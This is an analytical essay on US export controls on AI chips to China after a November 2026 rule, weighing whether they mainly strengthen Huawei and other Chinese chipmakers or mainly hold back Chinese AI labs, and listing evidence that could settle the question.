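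Chinese state media are more confident. Global Times' *Washington uses Nvidia's Huang as political leverage to expand tech restrictions* (2026) cites Chinese experts who warn that the curbs could backfire by speeding up domestic alternatives. Beijing wants Washington to lift the controls, so it benefits if Americans believe the warning.

On the other side, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in July that the United States "should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China". Amodei has a commercial interest because Anthropic competes with Chinese labs, just as Nvidia has one because it would profit from more sales to China. *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) welcomed the November rule and called for further measures. According to Hendrix's transcript, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, described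 AI as a race that will have a winner and said that both parties were "of one mind" on national security. Scott's opening statement did not address whether the controls help Huawei.

### How much access Chinese companies lose

The November rule clearly reduces access to rented chips, which provided nearly a third of Chinese companies' AI computing power. It is less clear that Washington was what kept companies in China from buying Nvidia chips. On 13 November, before the rule came out, the Chinese telecoms analyst Ma Jihua expected little direct effect on China's AI chip market because Nvidia had little room left to grow there (Zhang, 2026, *Nvidia CEO’s exit highlights mounting politicization of US tech*).

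Ma mainly blamed Washington for Nvidia's decline, but Beijing was also holding back H200s that American officials had approved. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* reports that US regulators had cleared nearly 900,000 advanced chips for Chinese buyers. Nvidia said Chinese restrictions prevented it from selling all the H200 products its licences covered. H200 shipments to China made up less than 1 per cent of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to 26 July, according to EconoTimes. Until Nvidia halted shipments in November, Beijing limited H200 purchases more tightly than Washington did.

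This objection is weaker against the rule itself, because Beijing had let companies rent Nvidia chips abroad. The Chinese government also seems to think it still needs American technology. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* cites a New York Times report that the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence service, had made getting around controls on AI technology a national priority. The government would have no reason to do that if it only wanted to reserve the market for Huawei.

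Chinese firms also have some ways around the restrictions. The same commentary cites an Epoch AI estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. McGuire points out that US rules do not prohibit selling AI chips to Chinese firms inside the United States. Aivres, the American affiliate of the blacklisted Chinese server maker Inspur, can therefore buy them without a licence. The assumption that the restrictions reduce China's access to chips is safest for large new clusters abroad and weaker for the country's total supply.

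### Where the lost demand goes

AsiaOne reported on 12 November that Chinese companies tried to rent more Nvidia chips when they first feared new restrictions. Reports that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese suppliers appeared only after the rule came out. Chinese chips seem to be the second choice for these companies.

Chinese chips are a better substitute for Nvidia's in inference than in training. By the end of November, Ma had told Tao that companies planning to run models on the H200 would have to change their plans, and that a long halt could speed up the shift to domestic chips. Chen Jing, of a Chinese research institute, said Ascend and Cambricon processors could already handle many inference tasks. Poe Zhao, who writes about Chinese technology, thinks Nvidia's chips still make top-level AI work faster and easier but "are no longer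 the only path", according to China Money Network. But the November rule restricts large groups of chips, which labs need most for training. Much of the demand it displaces is therefore for training, the work Chinese chips do least well.

Huawei also could not meet all of that demand. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress expected overseas capacity for Chinese companies to grow by 1.8 million H100-equivalents in 2027. Epoch AI puts Huawei's output in 2026 at about 880,000. Even if Huawei doubled its output in 2027 and sold every additional chip to companies that had lost capacity abroad, it would replace only about half of the lost growth.

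When factories are running at full capacity, new customers can raise the price without increasing output. Suppose Huawei can make 100,000 training chips a year and sells them for $20,000 each, earning $2 billion. If new customers push the price up by 30 per cent, Huawei earns $2.6 billion from the same 100,000 chips, and some of its previous customers go without. Benjamin Ho of Maybank told Kok and colleagues to expect a fierce fight for domestic computing power, with Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba best placed and start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax most vulnerable.

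The additional $600 million could still help Huawei later by paying for factories, memory and engineers. But the extra demand gives Huawei little new reason to expand, because buyers were already waiting more than a year for its latest chips before November.

The restrictions may matter more through their effect on investors' expectations of future demand. A chip factory takes years to build and longer to pay for itself, so its owners could lose money if Nvidia returned to China in the meantime. Washington made Chinese factories a riskier investment each time it relaxed its rules, as it did for the H20 and then the H200 in 2025. The economist Tan Kong Yam told Kok and colleagues that the main lesson for China was not to depend on the goodwill of individual American business leaders.

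The AI Overwatch Act, which McGuire expects Congress to pass by the end of the year, would bar sales of Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. That would reassure Chinese investors, though 18 months is short compared with the life of a factory. Beijing can also reassure them itself by blocking imports of Nvidia's chips.

### How demand could improve Chinese chips

More demand can improve software even when no more chips are available. If engineers make a program run 10 per cent faster on 500,000 Ascend chips that customers already own, the effect is the same as adding 50,000 chips, without using any more wafers or memory. Other users benefit too. Tao notes that the open-source project vLLM Ascend lists support for DeepSeek-V4-Pro on several Ascend configurations, so a company that wants to run the model does not have to write all the software itself.

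A shortage can even encourage this kind of work, because engineers with too few chips have to get more out of each one. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) argue in *Whack-a-Chip* that Tencent did this with its model Hunyuan-Large. Tencent used Nvidia's H20, which the controls allowed at the time, and made up for the weaker chip with better software and model design. The researchers conclude that these efficiency gains had eroded the advantage the United States got from its controls.

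The Tencent case partly supports Huang's argument, because engineers who could still buy a weakened Nvidia chip worked with Nvidia's software instead of Huawei's. It also supports opponents of sales, because the weakened chip was enough to produce a strong Chinese model, the outcome they want to prevent. This single case cannot show how much computing power Tencent lost because of the controls, or how good the model would have been on better chips.

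But engineers can only improve software for chips they can use, and a start-up waiting a year for its Ascend processors will find few faults in them during that time. Chinese engineers also divide their effort between the GPUs and custom chips that Cao describes, and software written for one design does not necessarily help another.

Money alone cannot get China better hardware, because the makers of some of the machines it needs are not allowed to sell them to China. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms expert, told Tao that the most advanced lithography machines remained a bottleneck. SMIC's total capacity grew by about 10 per cent in the year to September, from 1.02 million to 1.12 million eight-inch-equivalent wafers a month, but most of this capacity is for older kinds of chips.

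Controls on finished chips bring Huawei customers, while controls on chipmaking equipment limit how many chips it can sell them. Critics of "chip restrictions" often do not distinguish between the two. Huang's argument about a protected market applies only to controls on finished chips, whereas Amodei wants to restrict both chips and equipment. The proposed MATCH Act takes the same approach as Amodei. According to McGuire, it would ban exports of all ASML's immersion lithography machines to China. Such controls are a risk for investors in Chinese chipmakers. On 13 November, as shares in the Chinese chipmaker Cambricon headed for their best week in six months, the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics named stricter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment as a major risk for Chinese AI, according to China Money Network.

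Equipment controls can backfire too, but more slowly. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS, 2024) argues that US controls have pushed China towards removing American technology from its chip industry altogether. One method it describes is "design-out", in which Chinese companies replace American and allied technology. But Chinese toolmakers may need years to develop reliable replacements, and until then SMIC produces less.

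### What would have happened anyway

China was building its own chip industry long before the current controls, and the government set up its main semiconductor fund in 2014. No one can directly measure how much faster the industry has grown because of the restrictions, since that would require knowing how it would have grown without them.

Evidence from other Chinese industries is mixed. China came to dominate solar panels and batteries without an American export ban, so state support and a large home market can be enough to build a leading industry. Boeing and Airbus sold freely to Chinese airlines for decades, and China's own planemaker is still far behind. This fits the argument that access to foreign products can hold back a domestic rival, although airliners are also unusually hard to build and certify.

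ITIF's *Backfire* is the most detailed study of what US controls did to Huawei. It compares the company before and after the blacklisting of 2019 and finds that it recovered in some businesses but not in others:

| Huawei's share of the market | Before or at the start of the controls | Lowest point | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecoms equipment, worldwide | 29% (early 2018) | not given | 31% (2024) |
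| Smartphones, worldwide | 20% (2019) | almost zero | 4% (December 2024) |
| Smartphone processors, worldwide | 16% (mid-2020) | zero (mid-2022) | 4% (early 2025) |

ITIF also cites Huawei's claim to have replaced more than 13,000 components and redesigned over 4,000 circuit boards by 2023. Huawei's research spending grew proportionally more than that of Alphabet, Apple or Microsoft. This is good evidence that the controls failed to destroy Huawei, but weaker evidence that they made it stronger than it would otherwise have been. Huawei lost the most ground in smartphones and smartphone processors, the businesses that depend most on advanced chips, and by early 2025 it had recovered only a quarter of its peak share in processors.

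Comparing Huawei before and after the blacklisting also cannot separate the effect of the blacklisting from everything else that changed. ITIF itself says that Huawei had anticipated American action since 2012, and that the Chinese government gave it significant financial support after the restrictions began. The early preparation can support either side, because Huawei would have replaced some American parts even without the blacklisting, but it prepared out of fear of such restrictions.

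According to ITIF's study, Huawei's 910C gained in the Chinese market almost immediately after Washington blocked the H20 in 2025. This supports the idea that lost demand goes to Chinese chips. But Huawei still had foreign silicon and memory in stock then, so it had chips to sell to new customers. In November 2026 its order book was already full.

*Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compares patents in fields of technology that Washington restricted with patents in fields that it did not, using a method called difference-in-differences. For example, if American companies' patent applications in China fell from 100 to 70 in the restricted fields and from 100 to 95 in the others, the method would treat the fall of 5 as what would have happened anyway and attribute the remaining 25 to the restrictions.

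American patent applications in China fell by 12 to 40 per cent in the restricted fields compared with the unrestricted ones. Applications in China by Chinese companies and by other foreigners did not decline significantly. Chinese companies did file fewer patents abroad, and the study suggests that firms dependent on the American market had less reason to innovate as that market shrank. The study is therefore better evidence that American companies withdrew than that Chinese companies innovated faster.

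Washington restricts the technologies it considers strategic, and Beijing subsidises many of the same ones, so if Chinese companies patent more in a restricted field, the subsidies may be the reason. Patents are also an indirect measure, because a company can file hundreds of them without producing a competitive AI chip.

*The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) measures how much Chinese inventors rely on American science. The study matched scientific phrases in patents filed in China to research papers and counted which countries the papers came from. It found growing self-reliance, which suggests that withholding American research now does less to slow China down. But a lithography machine is much harder to replace than a published idea, and the trend alone does not show whether US restrictions caused it.

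None of these studies measures how much US controls sped up the improvement of Chinese AI chips, and the size of the effect is unknown. An effect is plausible, mainly because companies that for years ignored Beijing's encouragement to buy domestic chips are now moving their budgets to them.

### Whether the gain outweighs the loss

Chinese companies expect to lose time. Martin Lau told investors that Tencent's next generation of models could take longer to develop. Alibaba expects its cloud business to grow more slowly over the coming year and return to its previous pace in 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). That business grew by 53 per cent in the year to the third quarter, Chan reported, so even a temporary slowdown would cost Alibaba a lot of revenue.

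If the rule prevented all the overseas growth expected in 2027, Chinese companies would lose 1.8 million H100-equivalents. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million in 2030. By a rough calculation, the restrictions would have to account for 10 to 15 per cent of that output to replace the lost capacity, and the replacement would come three years late. In Epoch AI's less optimistic forecast for 2028, Huawei makes only about 1 million H100-equivalents with Chinese memory, so even doubling its output would not make up for the loss.

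The two sides disagree mainly about whether computing power in 2030 can make up for computing power missing in 2027. Defenders of the controls think the next few years matter most. A lab that has the best models first can use them to develop their successors, and a government can use them before its rivals have equivalents. Even a year's lead could matter a great deal if the strongest models can find weaknesses in the systems that protect military and financial data. The day before the Senate hearing, the National Security Agency and large technology companies urged organisations to upgrade their encryption because of advances in AI.

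CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* describes one of the controls' main aims as choking off China's access to the future of AI by restricting advanced chips. Judged by that original purpose, the controls work if Chinese labs have less computing power than they would otherwise have, even if Huawei's sales rise. The equipment controls are the main tool for preventing China from making its own advanced chips.

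Critics reply that American companies could permanently lose the Chinese market for the sake of a lead in models that may last only months. Once a Chinese company has rewritten its code for Ascend and trained its staff to use the chips, it has less reason to return to Nvidia. Huang valued China's AI market at $50 billion in 2025. ITIF estimates that American companies lost more than $33 billion in sales to Huawei alone between 2021 and 2024, money that could have paid for research. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, found that American suppliers lost about $130 billion in market value after Washington put export controls on their Chinese customers. That figure is based on share prices, which reflect investors' expectations, and does not count any benefit to national security.

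Those losses would be a stronger argument for selling AI chips if Beijing let companies buy them freely. Washington licensed the H200, but that did not win back the market. As long as Beijing decides how many American chips come in, it can take the ones it needs for training and save the rest of the market for Huawei. That gives China much of the benefit of American chips without the long-term dependence on Nvidia that Huang wants to preserve.

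Huang's comparison with 5G also supports his case less than it seems to. Huawei became the world's largest maker of telecoms equipment before the US blacklisted it, so American sales to the company did not prevent its rise. In 2019 American companies accounted for a third of Huawei's expenses and 33 of its 92 top suppliers, according to ITIF. Huang is right that a large home market helped Huawei grow, but a company can have that advantage with or without US export restrictions.

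The danger to American influence outside China will probably come later. Huawei cannot export many Ascends while it is short of them at home, and any Chinese customers who can no longer rent Nvidia chips make that shortage worse. The November rule may therefore delay Huawei's expansion abroad for the next year or two. The risk would grow if Huawei later built enough capacity to supply its new customers and still have chips to export.

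Some policies fall between unlimited sales and a complete ban. In his Senate statement, Huang said that America should always get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country. Washington took a similar approach when it licensed the H200 but blocked Blackwell. Defenders of the controls object that even older chips add to China's training capacity. The choice depends on how much influence each sale preserves for American software and how much computing power it gives China. Beijing's rationing has reduced the influence Washington gets from these sales.

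### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The two sides expect different things to happen between now and the end of the decade:

| What to observe | If the restrictions mainly strengthen Chinese chipmakers | If they mainly hold back Chinese AI |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's output | Rises well above forecasts made before November 2026 | Stays near those forecasts while prices and waiting times rise |
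| Platforms' AI budgets | Stay about the same size, with more money going to Chinese chips | Shrink because the companies cannot find enough chips |
| Labs that used to rent abroad | Train flagship models on Chinese chips | Release smaller models, or release them less often |
| Best Chinese and American models | The gap widens at first and then narrows | The gap keeps widening |

The gap between US and Chinese models will at first be weak evidence of whether the restrictions strengthen China's chip industry, because both sides expect it to grow. CNBC, citing Tao, reported that the loss of Nvidia chips and the crackdown on distillation could widen the gap through 2027. Changes in the gap from 2028 onwards will be more informative.

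Huawei's output is a better early sign than its market share, which can rise simply because Nvidia leaves the market. If output exceeds the forecasts, researchers would still have to check whether the cause was new orders, state money or a memory breakthrough that was already under way.

If Washington and Beijing both allowed Nvidia chips again, Chinese companies might go straight back to them, which would show that the move to Ascend was a response to scarcity. If they instead kept their main training work on Ascend, Huang's warning about losing the market for good would look much stronger.

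Researchers could also compare companies that rented most of their computing power abroad before November with companies that rented little. Both groups receive similar encouragement from Beijing, so if the heavy renters move to Chinese chips much faster, the rule is the likely cause. Few of these companies disclose where their chips are, but some publish their models' weights. Will DePue has used such weights to identify Nvidia chips. If the method also works for Ascend, Moonshot's Kimi K4 would be one of the first models worth testing, though it may not appear until mid-2027.
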